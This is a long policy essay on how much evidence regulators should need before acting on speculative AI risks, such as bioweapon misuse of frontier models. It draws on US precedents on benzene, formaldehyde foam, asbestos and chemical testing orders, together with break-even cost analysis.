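# How much evidence should be required before regulating speculative AI risks

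## What an evidentiary threshold is and who checks it

An evidentiary threshold is the amount and kind of evidence a regulator must have before it may take a given measure, such as ordering a company to test a product, limiting its use or taking it off the market. US agencies have worked under such thresholds for half a century, mostly in disputes about chemicals, pollution and drugs. Legislators in the United States and the European Union are now writing them for artificial intelligence, where many of the feared events have not happened.

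Suppose a regulator suspects that a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but nobody has yet used the model that way. What must the regulator show before it may act, and to whom?

The model in such a case will usually be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), extra duties concerning "systemic risk" apply under the EU's AI Act when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into networks. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, usually run by developers or outside testers shortly before or after the model's release.

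### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is something that could cause injury, harm is the injury itself, and risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Nuclear waste is a hazard anywhere, but the risk from waste deep in a salt bed may be small. A study by the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined risks as "probabilities times consequences". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted the study in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), a leading Supreme Court decision on how judges should treat uncertain science.

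A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense. An evaluation can establish that a model gives correct advice on growing a pathogen, but it provides no evidence of how many people would try to use the advice or whether they could have managed without it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues similarly that, in ordinary business uses, proof of general capability does not establish that the test conditions still hold in a particular workplace. An evaluation can overstate the risk in practice, but it can also understate it, because testers may miss what a determined user can get out of a model.

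Lawsuits for damages address harm after it happens. According to Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, AI harms fit that system badly, partly because many are still risks of future harm, and this helps explain why lawmakers have turned to regulating risk. The difficulty is older than AI. Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), which covers fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, observes that when regulators first become aware of such a technology, the information needed to decide how to regulate it is not yet available.

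### Triggers, burdens and standards of proof

A regulator's power begins with a statutory trigger, the words in a law that set what an official must find before the power arises. "Will endanger" seems to require a firm prediction. "May reasonably be anticipated" to endanger, the phrase Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act in 1977, allows more doubt, and "may present" a risk allows even more. A trigger need not mention danger. A developer crosses the EU's computing threshold by using a certain amount of computation to train a model, and no official has to determine what the model can do. That makes the threshold easy to apply, but it catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

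The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it determines who loses when evidence is missing. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that some legal systems divide it into a burden of production (bringing the evidence forward) and a burden of persuasion (convincing the decision-maker). Usually, whoever makes a claim must prove it, so an agency that wants to restrict a product must support the restriction. Licensing laws reverse this. For example, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show that the drug is safe and effective. If nobody has tested an AI model for biological misuse, the allocation of the burden may determine whether the model stays on the market. It would stay if the regulator carried the burden, but not if the developer did.

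Several scholars want to move the burden of proof to developers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) collects their proposals, one of which would have developers write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets the regulator's standards. They generally argue that developers know more about their models than regulators do. That is a strong reason to make developers produce test results, but a weaker reason to make them prove safety. A legislature could require the test results and leave the burden of proof with the regulator.

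The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that a fact is true. In US civil trials it is "more likely than not", or just over 50%, and in criminal trials it is the much stricter "beyond a reasonable doubt". This certainty is separate from the probability of the harm, though people easily confuse the two. A regulator can be very sure that a model carries a 2% yearly chance of disaster. If a risk of that size is enough to trigger regulation, the regulator has to prove that the 2% chance exists, not that the disaster will happen.

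### What the courts check

According to Wansley, a US agency must publish a proposed rule, answer significant public comments, and weigh the rule's costs against its benefits before courts review it. For major rules, a White House office reviews that analysis. Companies can flood an agency with comments, knowing that judges will later hold it to account for its replies. An agency with little information about a new technology is badly placed to rebut those comments.

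Someone who dislikes the final decision can then sue. The judges apply a standard of review, which sets how closely they check the agency's decision. They don't decide the matter from scratch, so they may uphold a finding they would not have made themselves. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, contains the two standards that matter most here. Judges must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and, in formal proceedings or where a particular statute says so, findings "unsupported by substantial evidence".

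Substantial evidence is a lower standard than its name suggests. It means "more than a mere scintilla", enough for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion, and the Supreme Court said in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) that the threshold "is not high". In that case, a former construction worker had claimed disability benefits, and an expert testified that the economy held 240,000 jobs of one suitable kind and 120,000 of another. She relied partly on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. The Court held, over three dissents, that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony. This might help an AI regulator somewhat, because much of the evidence about frontier models is in companies' confidential files. But *Biestek* arose from an informal benefits hearing, and the Court added that testimony without data can be too weak to qualify as substantial evidence.

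Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts it found to the choice it made. In his dissent in the 1980 benzene case (summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*), Justice Thurgood Marshall conceded that the substantial-evidence standard is somewhat more rigorous.

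*Baltimore Gas* shows how far a court may go in accepting an uncertain prediction. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions, including licences for nuclear power plants. To avoid arguing about waste in every licensing case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule with a table of standard figures. It assumed that none of the most dangerous waste would escape from long-term storage. The Commission admitted that this might be wrong because water could enter the store after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and that the evidence that a suitable site existed was "tentative but favorable". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1982 because it prevented the uncertainty from affecting the decision on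 any plant.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0. O'Connor stressed that the Commission had disclosed its doubts, and gave three reasons for accepting the zero. First, the Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, while separate programmes dealt with how and where to store the waste. Second, the zero was a single line in a cautious table, which overstated the releases before the store was sealed. Third, the Commission was making predictions, within its own expertise, "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". By then the dispute had taken more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

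The third reason has lasted the longest. Justice Brett Kavanaugh restated it as settled law for an agency's "speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments" in the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway for Utah oil. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, argues that the majority went beyond precedent by extending such deference to nearly every choice an agency makes under NEPA. *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction* (Thomas, 2025) reports that lower courts were following the ruling seven months later.

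These two cases give an AI regulator only limited guidance. NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose environmental effects but doesn't restrict any activity. In both cases, the agency had favoured letting the activity go ahead and the challengers wanted more caution. Deference at the frontiers of science therefore protects a reasonable prediction of safety as readily as a reasonable prediction of danger. It also covers only facts and forecasts, since judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. A regulator could expect latitude on how likely people are to misuse a model, but not on the meaning of "may present".

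### Two errors and a break-even rule

A regulator with incomplete evidence can make the error of regulating something harmless, which wastes money and may keep a useful product from people who would benefit, or the error of leaving something harmful unregulated. With the same evidence, a higher threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common, and reducing both requires better evidence.

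Trial standards reflect a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. The civil standard rests on the judgment that a wrongful win for either side is about equally bad, and the criminal standard on the judgment that a wrongful conviction is far worse than a wrongful acquittal. AI law has no agreed weighting of errors. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. However, the EU's general principle of proportionality requires regulators to fit their demands to their aims. Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the open problem as how to get meaningful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on providers.

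Wansley argues that while agencies wait for more evidence, young industries consolidate and gain political weight, so by the time an agency can justify a rule, it may no longer be able to pass one. He would let agencies impose temporary moratoria while they run experiments, though he concedes that for catastrophic risks, randomised experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical.

Economists and regulators have a tool for comparing the two errors when the benefit of acting is hard to measure. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, who had earlier run the White House office that reviews federal rules, calls it breakeven analysis: the regulator works out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. For a rare and severe harm, the unknown is usually its probability. Nieman Watchdog gives the underlying sum for counterterrorism spending, in which the benefit of a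 security measure equals the probability of a successful attack, times the losses, times the reduction in risk. Setting that benefit against the cost and solving for the probability produces a simple rule. Act if

p > C / (e × H)

where p is the yearly probability of the harm, C the yearly cost of the measure, H the size of the harm in money, and e the share of the harm that the measure averts. C has to include what users lose if a useful model reaches them late or never.

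In an invented case, misuse of a model would do $50 billion of damage. Mandatory safeguards would cost $200 million a year and avert 20% of the expected harm. Then e × H is $10 billion, and the safeguards are worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 2% a year ($200 million divided by $10 billion). A duty only to report test results and incidents would cost $10 million a year and avert 5%, so e × H is $2.5 billion and the break-even probability falls to 0.4%. The reporting duty does a quarter as much good at a twentieth of the cost, so a regulator needs only a fifth of the probability to justify it. These results depend on the guess at H. If the damage would be $5 billion, the two break-even probabilities rise to 20% and 4%.

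Both original figures are far below the 50% threshold used in civil trials. A regulator who applied that threshold would reject a $200 million measure with an expected benefit of $4.9 billion if the yearly probability of disaster were 49%. The civil test suits disputes over whether something happened, but it is a poor guide to whether to pay for protection against something that might happen.

A regulator may apply the same test again at a later stage, when it has several estimates of the probability and asks whether the true one is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Farber (2014), replying to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad*, calls it a mistake to decide on that basis alone when there is a small but significant chance of harm far above the break-even point. Suppose officials give nine chances in ten to a yearly probability of 0.1%, and one chance in ten to a probability of 30%.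 The true probability is then very probably below the break-even point of 2%, but the average is about 3.1%, so the safeguards pass.

All of this requires a probability, which may not be available for a harm without precedent. Sunstein argues that a bound is often enough, since a regulator who knows that the chance is at least 3% does not need to know whether it is 5% or 30%. Farber doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably bound it. What to do without even a bound became a central dispute in California's debate over AI policy. When the evidence leaves several possibilities credible, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each. If credible estimates in the invented case ranged from 0.5% to 5% a year, the reporting duty would be justified across the whole range, but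 the safeguards would be justified only above 2%.

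## Benzene and formaldehyde: when courts demanded numbers

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), judges upheld limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set on lead in gasoline. They let the agency combine inconclusive studies that pointed the same way, and did not require it to quantify the danger. Over the next fifteen years, other federal judges asked for much more, and struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation and a ban on asbestos. Nobody seriously denied that benzene and asbestos could kill. The arguments were about how large the risk was at the doses people actually received, and whether a milder measure would have been enough.

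### Benzene and the significant-risk test

Benzene is a common ingredient of motor fuel and solvents, and heavy exposure causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Under its general policy on carcinogens, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage without ruin. This put the burden of proof on companies, and they could not meet it because people vary so much in susceptibility. Even the industry's witnesses agreed that only a limit of zero could protect every worker with certainty.

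OSHA had strong evidence about high exposures but very little about exposures at or below the old limit. One study, by Dow Chemical, pointed to extra leukaemia at those levels, with three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when 0.2 were expected. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm. The study did not present this as proof. All three had probably handled other suspected carcinogens, and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years in a workforce of about 30,000, though he called his estimate "slightly better than a guess". OSHA rejected the estimate but offered no figure of its own, finding only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable". It put the costs at about $266 million for equipment, roughly $200 million in first-year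 operating costs, and $34 million a year after that.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA could therefore tighten a limit only after finding that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce it. He worried that, under OSHA's reading, each of the 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens on a government list could justify the strictest limit industry could bear, however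 small the risk.

OSHA therefore bore the burden of proof. It had to show, on substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. That phrase applies to whether the risk exists, not to whether a worker is harmed, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could satisfy it. But the test has the weakness Farber identified in relying on whichever estimate is more likely. An agency that estimated a 40% chance that a chemical kills one worker in ten, and a 60% chance that it is harmless, would fail the test despite an expected toll of 40 deaths per 1,000 workers.

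Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by a significant risk. If the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water are one in a billion, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour with 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well want to do something about it. The odds differ by a factor of a million, but they also cover different amounts of exposure, a single drink in the first case and regular inhalation in the second. Ten drinks a day for seventy years, at one in a billion each, add up to a risk of about one in 4,000. A risk figure means little until the agency says how much exposure it covers, and a figure for the risk of an AI model would have to be given as per use or per year.

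Stevens wrote that his test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could decide, largely as a matter of policy, how much risk was significant. It could also make cautious assumptions in interpreting the data, erring towards overprotecting workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. This partly repairs the weakness in the "more likely than not" test, because an agency may lean towards the higher of two respectable risk estimates. OSHA could also require air monitoring and medical checks at exposures below the limit, and use the results to check whether it had set the limit too high. The industry had never disputed its general power to order them.

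Only three of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof, the two examples and these allowances. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the rest, wrote that OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion when no known method would produce a reasonable number. He would also have required a rule's costs to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits. Justice William Rehnquist voted against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency. The four dissenters agreed with Powell that OSHA could act without a number. Five justices therefore opposed always requiring one, although lawyers remember the case for demanding quantification.

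Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that Congress had specifically instructed OSHA, when regulating toxic materials, to ensure as far as feasible that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", and that the plurality had overridden this instruction with a stock phrase from the statute's definitions. He also argued that direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for the foreseeable future. Leukaemia can take from two to more than twenty years to appear, nobody had kept good records of past exposures, and the 10 ppm limit was itself recent. Until the evidence existed, workers would bear the risk of the scientists' ignorance. An agency that had to find the risk significant before regulating would meanwhile either do nothing or present a guess as a finding.

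Stevens replied that OSHA had not tried to measure the risk. It had dismissed the industry's estimate partly because it believed that any risk at all required it to set the strictest feasible limit. The record supports him, because OSHA had calculated more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 workers for an earlier rule on coke ovens, so it knew how to produce such figures. His reply does not cover an agency that honestly tries to quantify a risk and cannot, and Powell's opinion is the better guide for that case.

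### What OSHA did with the test

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 ppm again, with a ceiling of 5 ppm for short exposures. This time OSHA had more data, including an animal experiment. In 1980, scientists had not yet managed to induce leukaemia in animals with benzene. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the workplace-health magazine The Synergist, OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, which is ten times the odds in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it did not think a lower limit was feasible for industry.

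Stevens had offered one in a thousand as an illustration. OSHA adopted it as a working benchmark and measured the risk over a 45-year working life. In its rule on hexavalent chromium, OSHA (2006) estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause 100 to 350 extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers, and called this "clearly significant" by the Supreme Court's standard. OSHA also compared the figure with the risks it had found significant in earlier rules, using its past decisions as a second benchmark. The new limit was about a tenth of the old one and would still leave a risk of up to nearly 50 per 1,000.

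For both benzene and formaldehyde, OSHA could regulate only if its numerical estimate showed a significant risk, and the strictness of the rule then depended on what was feasible. Costs mattered little in either step. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits. Once the agency had shown a significant risk, it could do much of what it had wanted to do in 1978.

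The test did stop some rules. In 1985 OSHA considered lower dust limits for mills that process cottonseed. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and had biological effects similar to those of textile-mill dust. But OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce. The experts unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, to protect the most susceptible and to gather evidence for an accurate assessment.

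The plurality's approach has lasted more than forty years, although Marshall predicted that it would not endure. In its 2025 notice *Benzene*, OSHA still treated significant risk as the finding it must make, and relied on the one it had made in 1987.

### Formaldehyde foam: 240 rats and 1,164 homes

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did produce a number, but a court rejected it. In April 1982, after a six-year investigation, the Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. Levels in homes were highest for several months after installation and then fell over several years. The Commission found an "unreasonable risk" of both cancer and irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, and it conceded that the ban could not stand without both findings.

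The estimate of cancer risk started from one experiment, in which the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology exposed 240 rats to an average of 14.3 ppm of formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week. After 24 months, 103 of them had nasal cancers. Other rats breathed 5.6 or 2.0 ppm, and neither group developed a statistically significant number of cancers. Homes with the foam averaged 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 ppm in homes without it. The concentration that gave the rats cancer was nearly 180 times the average in homes with the foam.

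The Commission estimated the cancer risk with a computer model called Global 79, which assumed that at low doses the risk falls in proportion to the dose and never quite reaches zero. For a person who spent 16 hours a day in a foam-insulated home for nine years, the model estimated an extra risk of between 0 and 51 in a million, without giving a most likely value.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had also ruled against OSHA's benzene limit, threw out the ban for lack of substantial evidence. Chief Judge Clark accepted that the rat study was valid and that officials could presume some cancer risk to humans. He objected to calculating the size of that risk from this one small experiment alone, writing, "To make precise estimates, precise data are required." With so few animals, he wrote,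 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have altered the prediction drastically. The doses had also varied, often reaching 17 to 20 ppm and once a nearly lethal 32.4 ppm.

The point about sample size is weaker than it sounds. If risk is proportional to dose, 20 fewer cancers out of 103 would lower the estimate by about a fifth, a small change in a range of 0 to 51. The serious doubts were about extrapolating from rats to people and from 14.3 ppm to 0.08 ppm, and testing more rats at the same dose would not have resolved either. Clark noted that the industry had raised substantial questions about such assumptions, but he did not rule on them.

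His criticism of the home measurements was stronger. The Commission had measurements from 1,164 homes, but 827 of them belonged to people who had complained about the foam. It never explained why it relied on this sample instead of testing randomly chosen homes. Canadian figures in the record suggest how much the choice of homes could matter. Formaldehyde levels averaged 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam, 0.040 ppm in randomly chosen homes with it, and 0.054 ppm in foam-insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries. The foam seemed to add more than three times as much formaldehyde in the last group as in the random one, although the Canadian study did not account for how long ago the foam had been installed. The Commission also had laboratory tests of nine wall panels, but the panels had spent nine to twelve months under black plastic in an open carport.

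The industry's evidence of safety was no better. The industry cited eleven studies of about 10,000 workers who had handled formaldehyde, none of which found a statistically significant increase in cancer. Clark replied that studies of that size would be very unlikely to detect a risk of one in 20,000. At that rate, 10,000 people would produce half a case on average. The evidence was weak on both sides, and because the Commission had the burden of proof, the foam stayed on the market.

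The court also rejected the finding on irritation. Clark agreed that the complaints identified "a real problem", but said they did not show how likely a typical household was to suffer. An expert committee had concluded that somewhat less than 20% of people might react to formaldehyde at 0.25 ppm. Clark called this conclusion "worth exactly nothing", because the committee had not said how severe the reactions would be and because 0.25 ppm was well above the usual level in the homes.

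Clark's ruling is stricter than Stevens's plurality opinion in the benzene case. Stevens would have let an agency use cautious assumptions, and an estimate of the highest plausible risk is one. Clark wrote that a prediction of "up to 51 in a million" gave the court no basis for review. The statutes explain part of the difference. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, an "unreasonable risk" is one whose severity and likelihood outweigh the harm the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers, which is close to the break-even rule. An upper bound on the risk can show only that a regulation fails this test. Showing that it passes requires a lower bound, and the Commission's was zero.

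CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing significant factual and legal errors, but failed to restore the ban. According to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, declined to appeal but told the Commission he did not disagree with the merits of the ban. In October 1983, the Commission still considered the foam hazardous and told its staff to monitor production and sales (CPSC, 1983).

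### Asbestos: ample evidence of harm, too little about the alternatives

EPA's asbestos rule rested on a large body of evidence. The agency began work on it in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 EPA ordered manufacturers to phase out almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed EPA to act against an "unreasonable risk", but required it to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection.

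In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991), writing for the Fifth Circuit, sent the rule back. EPA had compared no new regulation with no asbestos manufacturing, and had not worked out the costs and benefits of anything in between. It had rejected warning labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save. The manufacturers argued that such controls could cut workers' exposure from brakes by as much as 90%. Because a ban was the most burdensome measure the statute listed, EPA had to show that the less burdensome ones would be inadequate. It had skipped that step because it believed, much as OSHA had in the benzene case, that no level of exposure was free of risk.

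The court also faulted EPA for ignoring what people would use instead of asbestos. In a study commissioned by EPA, mechanical engineers warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes. Plastic pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos-cement pipe, is made from vinyl chloride, another carcinogen. Smith said EPA had to weigh credible evidence from companies that a substitute was dangerous, though he did not expect it to test every substitute.

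EPA's totals work out to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved for the whole ban, but the ban on pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life, and the ban on shingles $72 million to $106 million. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a far lower cost per life. Smith wrote that the court would have been tempted to uphold the ban on those products if the companies had disputed only EPA's figures. EPA also weakened its case by counting only the lives saved over the first thirteen years, although asbestos diseases can take much longer to appear.

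Nakayama (1992) defended the decision as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation, since giving up a useful substance has costs too. That is a good argument against the pipe and shingles bans. But the court went further and told EPA to consider the options in order, starting with the least burdensome, and to assess the costs and benefits of each. A company can nearly always think of another intermediate measure, and each needs its own forecast of compliance, costs and deaths. As a result, an agency can be quite sure that a product kills people and still lack the evidence required to ban it.

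According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the 1989 rule survived only as a ban on new uses of asbestos and on five kinds of product, such as corrugated paper and flooring felt. Rothschild (2024) reports that after the ruling EPA never again tried to ban a chemical's use under the Act, and that people long regarded the law as a dead letter.

In 2016, Congress deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and split the decision into two steps. EPA must first decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk, and it considers costs and substitutes when choosing among restrictions. The first step resembles the benzene test because both require an agency to establish the risk before the remedy is debated. Industry still relies on the older ruling, which the U.S.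 Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Amicus Brief Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2024) cited to the same court in a new dispute with EPA.

### Did the rulings freeze regulation?

An early law review comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the benzene decision a major setback for the agency. OSHA took nine years to restore the 1 ppm limit. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that during that time about 9,600 workers were breathing between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene, and another 370 were breathing more than 10 ppm. The decision also affected OSHA's other exposure limits. The agency adopted its original set in 1971 and updated it in 1989 (OSHA, 2014), but a federal appeals court vacated the update in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992).

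The defence of demanding numbers is that the agencies came back with better science. Rinsky's *Benzene and Leukemia*, a risk assessment from OSHA's sister research institute, extended earlier observations of a group of benzene workers, and the institute's director offered it as support for a lower limit. In 1986, the D.C. Circuit judges in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* called it undisputed that benzene posed significant health risks. OSHA's 1987 benzene rule survived, unlike its 1978 rule.

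For benzene, both sides have a point. Workers waited nine years for exactly the same limit, though OSHA then had a much stronger case for it. Some of that delay was OSHA's fault, because in 1978 it relied on a presumption when it could have attempted an estimate. The charge is more persuasive against the asbestos ruling, after which EPA left a whole statutory power unused for a generation. Even there, the court had practically invited EPA to return with a narrower ban on asbestos brakes for new cars, supported by a comparison with milder measures. All three disputes also passed through the Fifth Circuit, so the pattern may partly reflect that court's outlook.

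How much harm a delay does depends on what the regulator can learn in the meantime. Benzene did not change between 1978 and 1987, so every study of it in those years counted towards the new rule. Developers replace frontier models within months, and a regulator that spent nine years measuring the risk of one model would finish long after people had stopped using it. The monitoring that Stevens recommended suits these models better than a long study before any action, because it starts early and can adapt as the technology changes.

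## Untested chemicals: the evidence needed to order tests

Agencies and companies had studies to argue about in the disputes over benzene, formaldehyde and asbestos, but Rothschild writes that nobody has ever tested the safety of the vast majority of the chemicals Americans are exposed to in air, water and consumer products. A regulator that must show a risk before ordering tests cannot order them for these chemicals, because only the tests could show the risk. Manufacturers have little reason to run the tests themselves, since the results could be evidence against their own products.

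Congress tried to break this circle in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let EPA order tests with much weaker evidence than the agency needed to restrict a chemical.

### Two triggers in one statute

EPA could restrict a chemical under section 6 of the original Act only if it found that the chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk". The standard for requiring tests under section 4 was lower. EPA had to find that the chemical "may present" such a risk, that existing data were insufficient to determine its effects, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. Manufacturers and processors then ran the tests and shared the cost.

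Under section 4, missing data are part of the case for ordering tests, although they can defeat a ban. The House committee that worked on the bill explained that it had not required more evidence because if EPA could already determine that a chemical was dangerous, it should regulate the chemical rather than test it.

Under a second trigger in Section 4, EPA can require tests of a chemical without suspecting danger if companies make it in large quantities and substantial amounts reach people or the environment. The Fifth Circuit, which rejected the formaldehyde ban, generally upheld tests of the industrial chemical cumene on this ground, although it rejected EPA's finding about releases into water, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). The EU's computing threshold for AI models is the same kind of trigger.

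The standard for restricting a chemical is still hard to meet, even though Congress rewrote section 6 in 2016. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk that supported it. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the court found that substantial evidence did not support EPA's risk analysis and held that the agency could not dismiss information in the record without a robust justification.

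### The acid and the gloves

The leading case on section 4 concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a colourless liquid that factories use to make other chemicals. The process uses up all of the acid, so consumers never touch it. In May 1984 a committee of federal scientists recommended it for testing, partly because its structure resembles that of chemicals that cause cancer in animals. GAO's *EPA’s Reviews of Chemicals*, a fact sheet from Congress's audit office, explains that EPA had one year after such a recommendation to start a rulemaking or publish its reasons for not doing so. EPA proposed a test rule twelve days before the deadline. The final rule, issued in November 1986, required animal tests for harm to the fetus, 90-day animal tests for organ damage, and a study of how the body absorbs and processes the acid.

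The Chemical Manufacturers Association and four companies sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, with Chief Judge Wald (1988) writing the opinion.

EPA's evidence of toxicity was suggestive but poor. One study had reported fetal malformations in animals after single doses of the acid, but EPA called the study "inappropriate for assessing human risk". Another laboratory study, also flawed, suggested toxicity too. The acid resembles valproic acid, which was known to harm embryos and damage the liver in animals and humans. Two further studies had found liver changes in animals given the acid or similar chemicals. The animals in the single-dose studies had received 10 to 30 times the amount EPA expected to reach a worker in a spill. In one study at such doses, 71.1% of the exposed group showed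 fetal toxicity, compared with 4.4% of the unexposed group.

The court that rejected the formaldehyde ban had demanded "precise data" before accepting an estimate drawn from animals given high doses. Wald accepted high-dose studies because EPA was using them only to show why someone should study lower doses, not to make an estimate. She reasoned that if such studies did not count, EPA would have to wait until the government paid for better ones or a private researcher happened to publish some, although Congress had wanted the industry to pay. She concluded that the benzene and formaldehyde rulings did not apply because they concerned restrictions on products.

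EPA had no measurements of workers' exposure, so it inferred exposure from how the industry handled the acid. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year, at two manufacturing plants and roughly 100 processing plants whose safety practices probably differed. The workers filled and emptied drums, took samples and cleaned equipment. No federal rule required gloves, and the acid's smell was too mild to make workers avoid it. EPA concluded that occasional spills on the skin were likely.

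The industry replied that workers wore gloves and that the gloves worked. Its consultant had surveyed companies about glove use, and Eastman Kodak had soaked gloves in the acid for seven hours without any leaking through. EPA objected that the consultant had visited no sites, questioned only managers, and told them that their answers would be used to comment on the proposed rule. Kodak had tested only one of the five kinds of glove that workers used. The survey also supported EPA's case. A quarter of the companies reported occasional skin contact, 8% did not tell employees to wear gloves, and managers mentioned "small spills" and "minor splashes".

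### More than theoretical

Wald held that "may present" required only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk, rejecting the industry's argument that EPA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. The House committee had wanted tests of chemicals about which there was a "basis for concern" but too little information to predict the effects. Showing that a risk was more likely than not would often require the information the tests were supposed to supply. The industry's reading was also hard to reconcile with section 6. If testing required a probability above 50%, restricting a chemical would require an even higher one, yet section 6 required only a "reasonable basis" to conclude that the risk existed.

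The committee had also ruled out "mere conjecture or speculation", and Wald let EPA use its judgment when the probability fell between speculation and 50%. She quoted another appeals court, which had said that in these cases the agency must demonstrate "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". The judges still had to find substantial evidence in the record, a standard they apply more strictly than usual under this Act. But the evidence only had to support a suspicion, which is much easier than supporting a finding of harm.

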